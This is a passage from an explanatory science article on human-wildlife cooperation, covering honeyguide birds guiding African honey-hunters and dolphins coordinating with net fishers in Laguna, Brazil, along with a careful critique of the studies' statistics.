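The two honey-hunters watching for birds could hear which sound was playing, so they may have paid closer attention during their own call. But this is unlikely to explain a doubling, because a chattering honeyguide is hard to miss.

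### How accurately the birds lead

Attracting a honeyguide helps people find honey only if the bird knows where a nest is. In the 2016 study, 73 of the 97 hunts on which a honeyguide led people (75%) ended at one or more bees' nests, according to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*. On the other hunts, the bird may have known of a nest but given up before reaching it, or people may have overlooked the nest. In rare cases, a honeyguide leads people to another animal instead.

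The researchers also used GPS to compare the direction a bird first took with the direction of the nest. On 58 journeys to nests at least 80 metres from where guiding began, the bird's course over the first 40 metres differed from the true direction by an average of 1.7°.

The small average error means that the birds had no consistent bias to one side. A typical bird could still have been more than 1.7° off the right line, because errors to the left and right cancel out. If one bird set off 30° to the left and another 30° to the right, their average error would be zero. A separate test showed that the birds' courses were clustered around the direction of the nest, which is better evidence that they knew where they were going. Both results cover only journeys that ended at a nest, so any birds that set off confidently in the wrong direction are missing.

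Larger sets of records support the view that honeyguides help people find honey. Lloyd-Jones analysed 1,474 encounters between people and honeyguides around one village in Niassa. Honey-hunters recorded most of these with a smartphone app that used icons instead of text. The birds succeeded more often than not, and people found nests faster with them than without. If the hunters left the first nest alone, a bird sometimes led them to another. Mongabay reports that people across the reserve find three-quarters of their honey with the birds' help.

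### Swapping the calls

The 2016 experiment did not show why "brrr-hm" works. Honeyguides everywhere might be born with a liking for such sounds. Spottiswoode and Wood tested this by playing the Yao call and the Hadza whistle in both Niassa and the Kidero Hills of northern Tanzania, where the Hadza live. They made 77 walks in Niassa and 75 in the Kidero Hills. As a comparison, they also played shouted names, alternating Yao and Hadza voices at both sites.

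The researchers chose the sound at random just before each walk and used a recording of a different person each time. Hadza hunters may whistle for minutes, but they cut the whistles to about a second and a half to match the other sounds, so birds in Tanzania heard only a fragment of the local tune. The walks there lasted 30 minutes instead of 15, because bees and honeyguides are scarcer in the drier country, so it is safer to compare sounds within a site than between sites.

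The table gives the percentage of walks on which a honeyguide began to guide.

| Experiment | Yao call | Hadza whistle | Human words or names | Dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niassa, published 2016 | 66.7 | Not played | 25 | 33.3 |
| Niassa, published 2023 | 73.1 | 25.9 | 50 | Not played |
| Kidero Hills, published 2023 | 24 | 81.5 | 26.1 | Not played |

In Tanzania, the Hadza whistle was 3.26 times as likely to attract a guiding honeyguide as the other two sounds taken together, and the Yao call was no more effective than a shouted name.

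In Mozambique, the Yao call was about 2.8 times as successful as the Hadza whistle. The University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds* describes honeyguides there as almost twice as likely to respond to the Yao call as to the whistle, but the paper's figure of 1.96 compares the Yao call with the whistle and the names combined.

The Yao call's advantage over the names alone was much smaller, at 73.1% to 50%. When Spottiswoode and Wood tested this difference separately, they got a p-value of 0.097, which means that chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten if the two sounds were equally attractive. On its own, the later experiment is weak evidence that Niassa's honeyguides prefer the call to any human voice. The 2016 experiment strengthens that evidence. Together, the two experiments produced about 35 guided walks out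 of 50 with the Yao call and 18 out of 48 with human words. These totals are a rough comparison because the methods differed slightly, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

Spottiswoode and Wood suggest that voices did so well in Niassa because most people a bird meets there are likely to be interested in honey, so any voice is a fairly good cue. A voice is less informative in the Kidero Hills, where the Hadza share the land with Datoga herders, who do not hunt for honey. The researchers did not set out to test this explanation, and shouted names may also have done better in Niassa because they sound more like the Yao call than like the Hadza whistle.

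The researchers tested two explanations other than learning for the birds' preferences. If honeyguides were born liking both calls, both should have worked well at both sites, but neither did. The other explanation was that each call carried better in its home landscape, so birds heard it more often. They measured how much each recording faded between 3 and 30 metres at both sites. Whistles faded least at both, and how far a recording carried did not predict whether a bird came. Learning fits the results best.

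Local preferences could still be inherited, though Spottiswoode and Wood think this is unlikely because honeyguides across Africa show no obvious genetic divisions. This suggests that birds from different regions interbreed too much for inherited local preferences to build up. The evidence is indirect, and a more direct test would be to raise young honeyguides away from people and then play them both calls.

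The other main uncertainty is how many different birds took part. The researchers started each walk at least 500 metres from any earlier one, and at least 1,500 metres from others on the same day, to reduce the risk of meeting the same bird twice. Part of the Niassa study area has about 17 honeyguides per square kilometre, so repeats were probably uncommon there. Repeats are a greater concern in the Kidero Hills, where the birds are scarcer and the team did all 75 walks within 11 days. If a few birds answered the whistle several times, the evidence comes from fewer birds than the number of walks suggests. The two experiments also cover only two places.

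### Why the calls differ

In an earlier study, Hadza hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide and 0.5 without one. Spottiswoode and Wood combined these rates with the chances of attracting a bird to estimate how much a hunter gains by keeping to the local call. A hunter in the Kidero Hills who gives the local whistle has a 0.81 chance of attracting a honeyguide, and so can expect 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 2.8 nests an hour. One who uses the Yao call has a 0.24 chance, and can expect 0.24 × 3.3 + 0.76 × 0.5, or about 1.2 nests an hour, less than half as many.

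The same calculation would favour the Yao call if the birds had learned that one instead, so the choice of call is arbitrary in this respect, like the choice between two equally good codes in a signalling game. Laltaika's research in northern Tanzania, which Lloyd-Jones summarises, fits this. Calls were largely consistent within each of the four peoples studied but differed between them, at least where the partnership was still thriving.

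But a call also affects animals other than honeyguides, and this may have influenced which sound people settled on. Hadza men carry bows when looking for honey and will stalk any game they meet. They told the researchers that they whistle partly to "sound like birds". A whistle also carries further, which is useful where honeyguides are few. The Yao in Niassa do not hunt mammals on these trips and are more worried about walking into elephants, buffalo or lions, so a loud, obviously human noise could protect them.

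Spottiswoode and Wood built a simple model of this trade-off, in which a more conspicuous call attracts more honeyguides but frightens more game. For both honey-hunting and game-hunting, the model multiplies the share of time people spend on the activity, the energy it yields per hour, and the fraction by which the more conspicuous call raises or lowers that yield. The more conspicuous call is worth using if the product for honey is larger than the product for game.

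If people spend twice as long on game as on honey, and game yields twice as much energy per hour, the call is worthwhile only if the percentage it adds to the honey yield is more than four times the percentage it takes from the hunting yield. For example, a call that increased the honey yield by 50% would have to reduce the hunting yield by less than 12.5%. People who hunt no game on these trips lose nothing by being conspicuous.

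This explanation of why the Hadza whistle and the Yao do not is plausible, but it compares only two groups, which differ in many other ways. Nobody has yet tested whether antelope ignore the whistles or whether elephants avoid the trill and grunt.

### What the birds are born with and what they learn

Honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests, as cuckoos do, so the young never know their parents and cannot learn guiding from them. Yet young honeyguides try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest, and adults do the same in areas where people rarely follow. The urge to guide people therefore appears to be innate, as does the attraction to wax. People have known about that attraction since at least 1588, when a Portuguese missionary in what is now Mozambique wrote of a small brown bird nibbling the candles in his church, according to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide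 birds talk to people* (2016).

Other parts of the behaviour must depend on experience. No bird could inherit knowledge of which local trees contain bees, and the swapped calls suggest that it also has to learn which human sounds are worth answering. Learning thus adds a preference for the local call to an existing readiness to guide. That readiness makes the code easier to start, because a young bird that has never heard the call may still approach a person, lead the way and get some wax, which it can then connect with the sound.

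It is unclear whether each bird learns this alone or from others. Lloyd-Jones reports an estimate that about 24 honeyguides are likely to hear a hunter calling during an average-length hunt in Niassa. Since one bird usually guides, most of them would get little practice. The sounds and smells of a harvest attract other honeyguides, including young ones, so they could learn faster by watching. Spottiswoode and Wood consider social learning plausible but have not tested it.

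It is also unclear what a honeyguide understands. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg concluded that the bird "correctly attaches meaning" to the call (quoted in Why Evolution Is True), but the experiments measured only whether a bird came and whether people then found a nest. A bird could lead hunters to the same nests whether it understood what they wanted or had merely got wax more often after hearing that sound.

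## Field observation: how honey-hunters pay honeyguides, and who cheats

Once a bees' nest is open, the honey-hunters decide how much of it the honeyguide gets. The Yao and the Hadza, whose calls Spottiswoode and Wood compared, have opposite customs for sharing it.

Yao hunters keep the combs that contain honey and leave the rest for the bird. According to the broadcaster VOA, they lay the cleaned comb on a bed of leaves, which Spottiswoode calls a "beeswax salad". In *When wax wanes*, Lloyd-Jones, St Clair and colleagues (2022) studied piles weighing roughly 0.1 to 1.5 kilograms. A honeyguide in Niassa weighs about 48 grams, so even the smallest pile weighs about twice as much as the bird.

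Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014), in *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions*, found that honeyguides raised the Hadza's rate of finding nests by 560%. The birds also led them to nests that held more, and helped to supply 8–10% of their total diet. Yet the Hadza did not actively repay the birds, and hid, buried or burned comb that a honeyguide could have eaten. Hathaway (2014) reports in *Hadza foragers say hungry honeyguides lead them to more honey* that the Hadza told Wood this kept the birds hungry, so that they would keep leading people to nests.

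Both customs are meant to get birds to guide more, and both could work, over different lengths of time. A bird full of wax has little reason to guide again the same afternoon, but one that never gets any might eventually stop guiding. None of these studies compared how soon rewarded and unrewarded birds guided again.

The Hadza hide wax because leftover comb gives a bird an alternative to guiding again, not because they want the wax for themselves. Burning the comb works like destroying the weaker side's outside option in the bargaining models.

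### Why birds guide for people who hide the wax

The Hadza rarely get rid of everything. The birds usually find some scraps, and a 48-gram bird doesn't need many.

Without people, honeyguides could still feed themselves reasonably well, but they would get very little wax. Isack (1999), in *The role of culture, traditions and local knowledge in co-operative honey-hunting*, examined 319 wild bees' nests in northern Kenya, most of them in rock crevices or hollow trees. Only 4.3% had an opening wide enough that a honeyguide might reach the comb. The birds' usual diet of insects runs short in the dry months, when comb is most useful to them.

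Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading people to a known nest takes effort worth 1 to the bird, and that the scraps are worth 5. The bird then gains from guiding if it gets scraps more than one time in five. If people left a pile of wax worth 50, the bird would gain even if it got the wax only one time in 40. Hunters who leave only scraps may therefore still give the bird enough to make guiding worthwhile, and generous hunters give it much more than it needs.

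### What hunters say about paying

The Hadza are not the only people who withhold wax. For *Understanding the mutualistic interaction between greater honeyguides and four co-existing human cultures*, Laltaika (2020) interviewed 129 men in 12 villages in northern Tanzania. Of these, 110 belonged to four peoples who hunt for honey, and 19 were Datoga, who buy it.

| People | Men interviewed | Have withheld wax | Say the bird must be paid in the end | Get some honey from hives |
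|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 29 | 97% | 86% | None |
| Ndorobo | 24 | 75% | 100% | None |
| Sonjo | 30 | 62% | 87% | 40% |
| Maasai | 27 | 33% | 100% | 33% |

The question was whether a man had ever concealed or burned the wax, so a yes could mean once or every time. Most of the men who had done so also thought the bird had to be rewarded eventually. Many of them, then, withhold the wax to delay the reward until the last nest of the day. Some Maasai hide the wax until their bucket is full and then reward the bird.

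The Ndorobo, traditionally hunter-gatherers, have a cleverer method. When a honeyguide shows them a nest, they pretend not to see it and keep walking, and the bird usually leads them to another. Laltaika saw this on both of the Ndorobo hunts where a bird guided the party. The hunters opened one or more nests and left a reward only after the bird had shown them more than four. They went back for the others later the same day. Isack describes the same trick among the Boran of Kenya. The bird leads the hunters to several nests for one reward, although it may also find scraps at the other nests after the hunters return to them.

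People in Eswatini describe a more generous custom. Nhlabatsi and colleagues interviewed 80 honey-hunters and three specialised beekeepers there. All 77 hunters who had used honeyguides said they rewarded the birds, nearly always with comb containing bee larvae. Four admitted to occasionally hiding wax. One did it to punish a bird for guiding badly, one to be shown another nest, and two for fun.

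The two groups also expect different things from a bird they haven't rewarded. In northern Tanzania, 84% of the hunters said it would lead them to more nests, and only two men mentioned a bad consequence. In Eswatini, 79% said it would retaliate, either by refusing to guide them in future or by leading them to something harmful, usually a snake.

### Whether unpaid birds take revenge

If honeyguides punished people who failed to reward them, the birds would have some power over the size of the reward. In *To Bees or Not to Bees*, Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) looked for evidence of this and found published accounts, from 14 African honey-hunting cultures, of birds leading people to animals other than bees. Four of those cultures explain it as punishment. The Yao think the bird is warning them of danger.

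Honeyguides do lead people to other animals, but rarely. In 2018, four of 108 guided hunts in Niassa ended at one: a puff adder, a black mamba, a rock python and a dead galago (a small nocturnal primate). None of the researchers' roughly 350 successful hunts in other years did, so the overall rate was just under 1%.

The birds seem to have led people to these animals deliberately. Each bird went quiet on arrival, as honeyguides do at a nest. Usable sound recordings exist for two of the four trips, and on both the bird had first switched to the call that often means bees are close. Other meetings with snakes were coincidences. In 2023, hunters said that a honeyguide had led them to a spitting cobra, but the bird didn't stop or go quiet there, and it went on to a bees' nest.

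To test for punishment, the researchers took 11 hunts and checked how often people had harvested the nest on earlier hunts within 1.5 kilometres and seven days. They counted a bird as rewarded if people had harvested the nest. Before the four hunts that ended at other animals, people had harvested on 50%, 0%, 75% and 0% of the earlier hunts, an average of 31%. Before the seven that ended at bees, the average was 57%.

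The paper correctly reports no significant effect (p = 0.32), but the difference is in the direction expected from punishment. In the python case, the same bird had shown the party a bees' nest five minutes earlier, and the hunters had chosen not to harvest it. This test can't settle the question because there were only four unusual hunts and there is no way of knowing whether the same birds took part in the earlier hunts.

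The other reasons for doubting punishment are better. A dead galago is harmless, and the snakes posed little threat to experienced hunters, who worry more about elephants and buffalo. To benefit from punishing a cheat, a bird would have to recognise that person, meet them again, and get them to leave a better reward afterwards. But a Niassa honey-hunter ranges over more than 812 square kilometres. If honeyguides were as common throughout that area as they are near the village, it would contain over 13,000 of them, so any one bird would have little chance of benefiting from the punishment. The Tanzanian hunters who withhold wax also do not report being led to snakes in return.

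Lloyd-Jones and colleagues think the birds make mistakes. A honeyguide has to remember the locations of many things, including bees' nests and its wax stores, and choose a destination quickly when a person turns up. It may sometimes pick a place where it saw a snake. This explanation fits the observations best, but the researchers reached it mainly by ruling out the others and did not test the birds' memory.

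The belief that honeyguides punish hunters who don't pay could benefit the birds even if it is mistaken. A story about one encounter with a mamba can give everyone who hears it a reason to leave wax for the next bird. All 21 Yao hunters whom the researchers asked said they paid partly so that honeyguides would keep warning them about dangerous animals. In Eswatini, 30 of the 77 hunters said a bird had led them to something other than bees, and 23 gave fear of a dangerous animal as a reason for paying. Two suspected that elders frighten boys with the story on purpose to teach them to pay, which would mean that people are enforcing payment on the birds' behalf.

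This belief probably explains only part of why hunters reward honeyguides. More of the Eswatini hunters said they rewarded the birds to encourage future guiding (56%) or to return a favour (45%) than out of fear (30%). The Boran also traditionally believe that an unrewarded bird may lead them to dangerous animals, yet they withhold comb when they want the bird to show them another nest. The belief may also have arisen to justify an existing custom.

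### Birds that eat without guiding

Rewarding a particular honeyguide is difficult, because any other bird can eat wax left on the ground. Biologists call an animal that finds food a producer and one that eats what others have found a scrounger. In *Guides and cheats*, Cram and colleagues recorded 180 encounters with 91 individually recognisable honeyguides in Niassa. The birds guided in 69 of the encounters (38%) and scrounged in the rest. Forty-seven birds only scrounged, nine only guided and 35 did both.

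The researchers found very little consistency in what individual birds did and concluded that most switch between guiding and scrounging. The counts don't show that half the birds are cheats by nature, because they met each bird only about twice on average. If every honeyguide guided on 38% of encounters and scrounged on the rest, 62% of the birds met once would look like pure scroungers, as would 38% of those met twice. The researchers also counted as a scrounger any bird that approached the calling hunter without offering to guide, and some of those birds may not have known of a nest nearby.

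Honeyguides with longer legs guided less, perhaps because bigger birds can push others off the wax. Among females, the modelled chance of guiding ranged from under 3% for the lightest to 82% for the heaviest. Light females probably belong mostly to a lineage that lays its eggs in the burrows of ground-nesting birds, and they may have been busy looking for burrows because the study took place in the breeding season.

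Even if scroungers eat as well as guides do, birds seem to guide partly because the guide often gets to the wax first. After 23 hunts with a known guide, the researchers set wax-baited traps at the harvested nest, and they caught the guide first in nine cases (39%). They estimated that the guide would have arrived first only 5.6% of the time if all the honeyguides within earshot of the hunter had been equally likely to do so, so guiding improved its chances about sevenfold. The first bird can take the fresh white comb that honeyguides like best, and may carry some away to store.

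The sevenfold figure depends on how many birds compete for the wax, and some birds that hear a hunter may not go to the nest. If only three birds had come to a typical site, the guide would have been first a third of the time by luck. It was first at only 9 of the 23 sites. The guide probably has an advantage, but its size is uncertain.

Other species also eat the wax left for honeyguides. For *When wax wanes*, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues put automatic cameras beside 26 piles of wax left in the Yao manner. Counting one sighting elsewhere, they found ten species eating comb, among them baboons, squirrels, honey badgers, civets and two other kinds of honeyguide. Greater honeyguides were the first species to feed at 18 of the 26 piles and got some wax at 23. The chance that a pile was completely gone was 19% after one day and 53% after two. Baboons fed at only seven sites but finished the wax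 at four of them.

The researchers argue that these animals encourage guiding by eating the rewards left for honeyguides. Honeyguides feed by day, and people open nests by day, so the guide can usually eat before the badgers and mongooses arrive at night. A scrounger that turns up two days later may find nothing. The badgers and mongooses therefore take more from scroungers than from guides, which makes guiding the better choice.

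Competitors plausibly make guiding more worthwhile relative to scrounging, but the evidence is mixed. Honeyguide visits to a wax pile fell by 89.5% after one of the three most destructive competitors had fed there, but much of that fall was because the wax did not last long afterwards. Visits per daylight hour while wax remained fell only from 0.92 to 0.74. Birds that came late did not leave sooner either, and spent their time picking over the poorer comb. Individual honeyguides were indistinguishable on camera, and the study had no comparison area without baboons or badgers. Even if competitors do favour guiding, they might still leave guides with less wax overall.

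The same reasoning suggests another explanation for why the Hadza custom works. If hunters leave only a few crumbs, the first bird eats them all and scroungers get nothing. Hiding wax could then encourage guiding even if hunger plays no role.

### Who sets the price

People have wide control over the honeyguide's reward, since they decide whether to open a nest, how much wax to leave and when to leave it. Honeyguides guide people who leave a kilogram of wax and people who burn as much of it as they can, and in the playback experiments they readily answered the Hadza whistle. A bird cannot negotiate, and it probably does not punish. It can refuse to guide, which sets a minimum reward, but the Hadza case suggests that this minimum is low.

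However, people cannot force a honeyguide to lead them or ensure that the bird that led them gets the wax. They also don't decide how much a bird eats over a season, which depends on both the number of harvests and how much wax people leave at each. The Hadza go honey-hunting more often in the high season than their neighbours do, so a bird there could get many small meals while a bird elsewhere gets a few large ones.

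Whether honeyguides gain overall is hard to establish. The Leakey Foundation's *Why it's crucial to safeguard the ancient practice of finding wild honey* lists several benefits to people, including bigger harvests, food security and income. The birds get access to energy-rich wax, but none of these field studies compared birds that work with people and birds that don't, so they don't show whether cooperating helps the birds live longer or raise more young.

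Interviews cannot fill the gap, because hunters may describe what they think they ought to do instead of what they do. The Eswatini hunters, for example, may have wanted to appear grateful. Cameras record visits but not how much a bird ate. Guiding also carries risks for the bird, such as calling loudly where a hawk might hear.

Most hunters in Eswatini leave some comb inside the nest and seal the hole so that the colony survives. This may provide more wax for honeyguides in later years, but for now it leaves them less wax and more live bees around them. People can also return to the nest later without a guide.

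The best evidence that honeyguides benefit from guiding is that they keep offering to guide people. This evidence would be stronger if guiding were entirely learned, because animals tend to drop learned habits that don't benefit them. An inborn urge to guide could persist for many generations after it stopped being useful. A better test would be for hunters to leave randomly chosen amounts of wax while researchers followed ringed birds for several years.

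### When people no longer need the bird

Small rewards have not ended the partnership in any of these studies. A more serious threat is people losing interest in wild honey. Isack describes how this happened among the Boran. Shop sugar replaced honey in tea, hospital drugs replaced it as medicine, and the government banned the beer that people brewed from it. Beehives were a more reliable source of the honey people still wanted. Beekeepers know where their hives are and usually harvest at night, so they don't need a honeyguide.

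Children also stopped learning the skill. Schoolchildren in the town of Sololo had had 86% of their encounters with honeyguides while herding animals, and school was taking them away from herding.

Sugar doesn't always have this effect. Eswatini is Africa's third-largest producer of cane sugar, but boys there still hunt for honey, mostly because they enjoy it. Only 12 of 79 hunters relied much on selling honey. Beekeeping is still small-scale, and ten of the 15 beekeepers interviewed had no more than ten hives, but the three who specialised in it did not hunt for honey because they found keeping bees easier and safer. Of the 80 hunters, 56 expected people and honeyguides to keep working together, though 30 of those expected a decline. Nhlabatsi and colleagues recruited people through a radio advert for honey-hunters, so they probably missed those who had lost interest.

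In northern Tanzania, honey from hives has only partly replaced wild honey. Many people there believe wild honey is better medicine, and the Maasai prefer it for blessings. Hunters also have a financial reason to keep hunting, since twenty litres of honeybee honey can sell for as much as 10 to 15 days of basic wages. People who had noticed a change in honey-hunting often blamed beekeeping, but Laltaika thinks the loss of trees and flowers to drought and grazing is a bigger threat than beekeeping to the Hadza and Ndorobo, who hunt the most.

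The bargaining models predict that people with a substitute for the bird will reward it less. Yet a third of the Maasai get honey from hives, and the Maasai are the least likely to withhold wax. Laltaika suggests that beekeepers are less eager to be shown another nest, so they have less reason to keep the bird hungry. Hives are not the whole explanation, because the Sonjo also keep bees but withhold wax more often. Hives may affect the birds mainly by reducing the number of hunts, rather than the birds' share of each one.

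Some community leaders told Laltaika that honeyguides would keep offering to guide even if people forgot how to follow, because the birds are born with the habit while people have to learn it. But Isack observed that honeyguides around Nairobi, Naivasha and Nakuru no longer readily guide. Both could be right if young birds start out willing and give up when nobody follows them.

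## Long-term tracking of dolphins and fishers in Brazil

In Laguna, a city in southern Brazil, researchers have compared dolphins that work with people and dolphins that don't, a comparison missing for honeyguides. Fishers and Lahille's bottlenose dolphins have caught mullet together there for at least 140 years, according to Scientific American's *A Famed Dolphin-Human Fishing Partnership Is in Danger of Disappearing*. Researchers can follow individual dolphins for years because the resident population is only about 55 and natural marks on their fins identify them in photographs.

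### One cast, second by second

The main fishing site is a beach about 100 metres long, on the canal that joins Laguna's lagoon to the Atlantic. Fishers stand in a row in the shallows, at the edge of a steep drop, and throw their nets by hand. They can't see the fish, because visibility in the canal is a metre at best.

In *Foraging synchrony drives resilience in human–dolphin mutualism*, Cantor, Farine and Daura-Jorge (2023) timed each step of the interaction. Dolphins drive a school of mullet towards the row of fishers. A dolphin then makes an abrupt movement, usually a deep dive, about 12 metres from where the nets will land. The fishers cast an average of 7.8 seconds later, and the nets take about 20 seconds to sink and close over the fish.

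The dolphin is already hunting by then. When the fishers catch something, it begins to make "terminal buzzes", the very rapid echolocation clicks that dolphins produce as they close in on prey, after about 12 seconds. It stays under water for about two minutes. The falling nets break up the school, which probably makes single fish easier to catch, and sonar images show dolphins taking mullet out of the nets. In interviews, 61% of experienced fishers said they could feel this happening.

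The team used several instruments at once over 44 days in the mullet seasons of 2018 and 2019. A sonar camera filmed the fish in the murky water, drones filmed the dolphins and the net casts from above, and hydrophones (underwater microphones) recorded the dolphins' clicks. GPS wristbands showed that fishers moved into the water when dolphins arrived. Observers on the beach recorded the casts and counted the catch.

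To study the dolphins over a longer time, the team also used boat surveys from three periods between 2007 and 2018. Researchers followed a fixed 30-kilometre route on 142 days and photographed every dolphin they met. The team also drew on interviews with 177 fishers and on 2,524 daily police reports, which showed where officers had confiscated illegal nets.

### How often the coordination fails

Cantor and colleagues sorted 2,805 events by whether a dolphin gave the cue and what the fishers did. They judged each cast by its timing and its distance from the dolphin, regardless of whether it caught any fish.

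| What happened | Share of events | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| A dolphin gave the cue and fishers cast promptly and nearby | 45.8% | 1,285 |
| Fishers cast without a cue | 33.9% | 951 |
| A dolphin gave the cue and fishers cast too late or too far away | 11.7% | 328 |
| A dolphin gave the cue and nobody cast | 8.6% | 241 |

Dolphins therefore gave the cue about 1,850 times. Fishers responded well to 69% of these cues, misjudged 18% and did not act on 13%, even though dolphins and fishers have worked together there for more than a century.

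These failures matter because most of the fish come from well-coordinated events. About half of all events with a cast were synchronous (the first row), but these produced 74% of the 433 successful interactions and 86% of the 4,955 mullet. A synchronous event was therefore nearly three times as likely to bring in fish as one with an uncued or misjudged cast, and on average it brought in about six times as many. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for fishing effort and the availability of mullet.

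Not every event outside the first row was a mistake. Throwing a net takes little effort, so a fisher may reasonably cast without a cue. A fisher who ignores a dolphin may have judged that the fish were out of reach. The breakdown also leaves out the dolphins' errors, such as dives with no mullet near the nets. A fisher would need to know how common these errors are to judge how useful the cue is.

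The error rate also depends on how researchers count errors. In *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability*, Machado, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2026) analysed 14 days of the 2018 season and found that fishers ignored a cue in only seven of 511 events. Synchronous events again accounted for 86% of the fish caught, but this is only a partial check on the earlier result because both studies used observations from the same season.

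Even when they coordinate well, fishers often catch nothing. Brandl, Valle-Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological synchrony among human fishers during collective hunting with wild dolphins*, followed groups of fishers at the same beach in 2023 and 2024. The groups caught fish in only 6.5% of the minutes in which at least one member cast a net.

### What the fishers gain

The best-known result from Laguna is that fishers' odds of catching mullet are 17.07 times as high when dolphins are present. The 2023 paper describes fishers as "17 times more likely" to catch mullet, and Scientific American repeated this, but the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4.

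An odds ratio can be very misleading if people read it as a ratio of probabilities. In Myanmar, where fishers work with Irrawaddy dolphins, Smith, Tun and colleagues (2009) found that 86% of casts with dolphins in 2006 caught something, compared with 32% of casts without them (*Catch composition and conservation management of a human-dolphin cooperative cast-net fishery*). A cast was therefore 2.7 times as likely to catch something with dolphins, but the odds ratio is 13.6.

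At Laguna the two measures are closer because catches are much rarer. If a cast with dolphins had a 10% chance of success, an odds ratio of 17.07 would imply a chance of about 0.65% without them, which is 15 times lower. The popular wording is therefore only a slight exaggeration, though still wrong.

A bigger problem is the uncertainty in the odds ratio, which has a 95% confidence interval from 3.65 to 304. The estimate comes from 751 casts, and probably very few of those made without dolphins caught anything, so one or two more successes among them could have changed it a lot. The data are good evidence that dolphins help, but they are too imprecise to tell whether the odds rise fourfold or a hundredfold. The estimate of catch size is more precise. Fishers caught 3.75 times as many mullet with dolphins present, with an interval from 1.35 to 13.8.

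Both estimates compare times when dolphins were present with times when they were absent. Later papers, including the one by Machado and colleagues and the review *Facilitative interspecific interactions in marine vertebrates across scales*, describe the 17-fold figure as the effect of fishing in synchrony, which is a different comparison.

Another possible problem is that dolphins turn up when there are more fish. Cantor and colleagues adjusted for this using mullet availability estimated from conditions such as wind and tide. Machado and colleagues counted the fish in the sonar images directly, using a deep-learning model. Over 84 hours of observation, the number of dolphins did not follow the number of mullet. With both measured in standard deviations, synchronous foraging had 2.44 times as strong an effect on the catch as mullet abundance.

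This doesn't show that coordination can make up for a lack of fish. The mullet counts were hourly averages, but a school may be within reach for only a moment, which the dolphin's cue marks. The result fits the idea that knowing when to cast matters more than fishing in an hour when mullet are plentiful. The model didn't account separately for the number of nets thrown, so some of the effect may come from people casting more often when dolphins gave cues.

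### What the dolphins gain

Researchers have not yet measured how many fish the dolphins catch with or without people. The evidence that they eat better with people comes from how they behave after a cast. After synchronous events, dolphins stayed under water for an average of 124 seconds when fishers caught fish and 100 seconds when they didn't, compared with 78 seconds after poorly coordinated events. The dolphins also made more buzzes when the fishers responded well.

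A buzz shows that a dolphin is pursuing a fish, but not that it catches one. According to Machado and colleagues, the earlier result was that dolphins were almost three times more likely to hunt actively. The marine review says they were nearly three times more likely to succeed, which goes beyond the evidence. A large school would also give both partners more to catch, so a long dive after a successful cast doesn't prove that the net helped the dolphin.

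The evidence on survival is more direct. Cantor and colleagues used the boat surveys to compare 23 dolphins that often worked with fishers, 21 that did so occasionally and 21 that never did. The two cooperative groups had about 13% higher survival than the group that never cooperated. New dolphins joined all three groups at similar rates, so there is no sign that cooperating also led to more offspring.

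Cooperative dolphins seem to survive better because they avoid illegal nets, and extra food may have little to do with it. Some people illegally set trammel nets, which entangle dolphins, across much of the lagoon. Of 12 dead dolphins that washed up between 2016 and 2018, six had become entangled. Dolphins that didn't cooperate were 3.3 times as likely to die this way, probably because they roamed the whole lagoon while cooperative dolphins stayed near the fishing beaches.

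Working with some people therefore appears to protect dolphins from other people's nets. In the bargaining models, illegal nets worsen the dolphins' outside option. Removing the nets would shrink the measured benefit of cooperation even though the dolphins would be better off, so the 13% figure is a poor guide to how well the fishers treat them.

Cooperation itself may not cause the difference in survival. A dolphin that stayed near the canal but ignored the fishers might be just as safe, and the dolphins that cooperate could be healthier or more cautious to begin with. The survival estimates also come from repeat sightings, so a dolphin that left the area for good would look like one that had died. This could exaggerate the difference if dolphins that range widely are more likely to leave.

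### Is the dive a cue or a signal?

Cantor and colleagues usually call the dive a cue, but they also write that the dolphins are "signaling when prey are within reach of fishers' nets".

Some evidence suggests that dolphins dive to make people cast their nets. TheScienceBreaker's *The fate of a century old partnership between humans and dolphins* calls the dives and slaps "stereotypical", meaning they have a regular form, as signals often do. The dolphins also bring the fish to the people first, and their next move depends on whether the people respond well. In the Max Planck Society's *Cooperation between dolphins and humans*, Cantor says the team had not previously known that dolphins "were actively coordinating their behavior with the fishers".

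A dolphin can coordinate with people without signalling to them. It could learn to herd mullet towards a row of fishers because the nets break up the school, and then dive only because it is about to feed. The fishers would see the same dive whether or not it was a signal.

A better test would compare how often dolphins make the same movement with and without fishers present, after herding fish to the bank. Machado and colleagues recorded only four events of dolphins foraging at the site with no fishers in the water, which is too few for this comparison. Researchers could also check whether dolphins repeat the movement after people ignore them, as an animal trying to get people to cast might.

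For now the answer makes little difference to a fisher, who benefits from casting either way. It would matter more if dolphins prompted casts that helped only the dolphins, but none of the studies reports such deception.

### Skill and turn-taking

Fishers differ in how well they read the dolphins. Cantor and colleagues link experience to how well people synchronise their casts and how much they catch. Taipei Times (2023) reports that residents class individual dolphins as "good", "bad" or "lazy", depending on how well they hunt and how readily they work with people. Brandl and colleagues note that more fishers get into the water when a good dolphin is around. This is a mild form of partner choice, because people can ignore a bad dolphin but can't replace it with a better one.

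The fishers also have to manage competition among themselves. They take places on the beach in order of arrival, and anyone who catches fish with a dolphin's help must give up their spot if others are waiting. Some form long-term alliances in which they share spots and split the profits. Brandl and colleagues fitted 24 fishers with heart sensors to see whether people who fished together had matching heart rhythms. The match was closer among fishers who cooperated, but groups with more closely matched rhythms in one frequency band caught fish less often. Only 43 of the minutes they analysed included a catch, so it is too early to draw practical lessons.

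Dolphins may also coordinate with one another. In *The influence of dolphin group coordination on cooperative foraging with humans*, McGarvey, Daura-Jorge and colleagues (2025) used drones to track groups of dolphins as they surfaced near the fishers. People were more likely to catch mullet when the dolphins approached from different directions and timed their dives consistently. The drones filmed only 45 interactions, and people caught fish in nine of them, according to Science News' *Dolphins and humans team up to catch fish in Brazil*.

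### The forecast of a collapse

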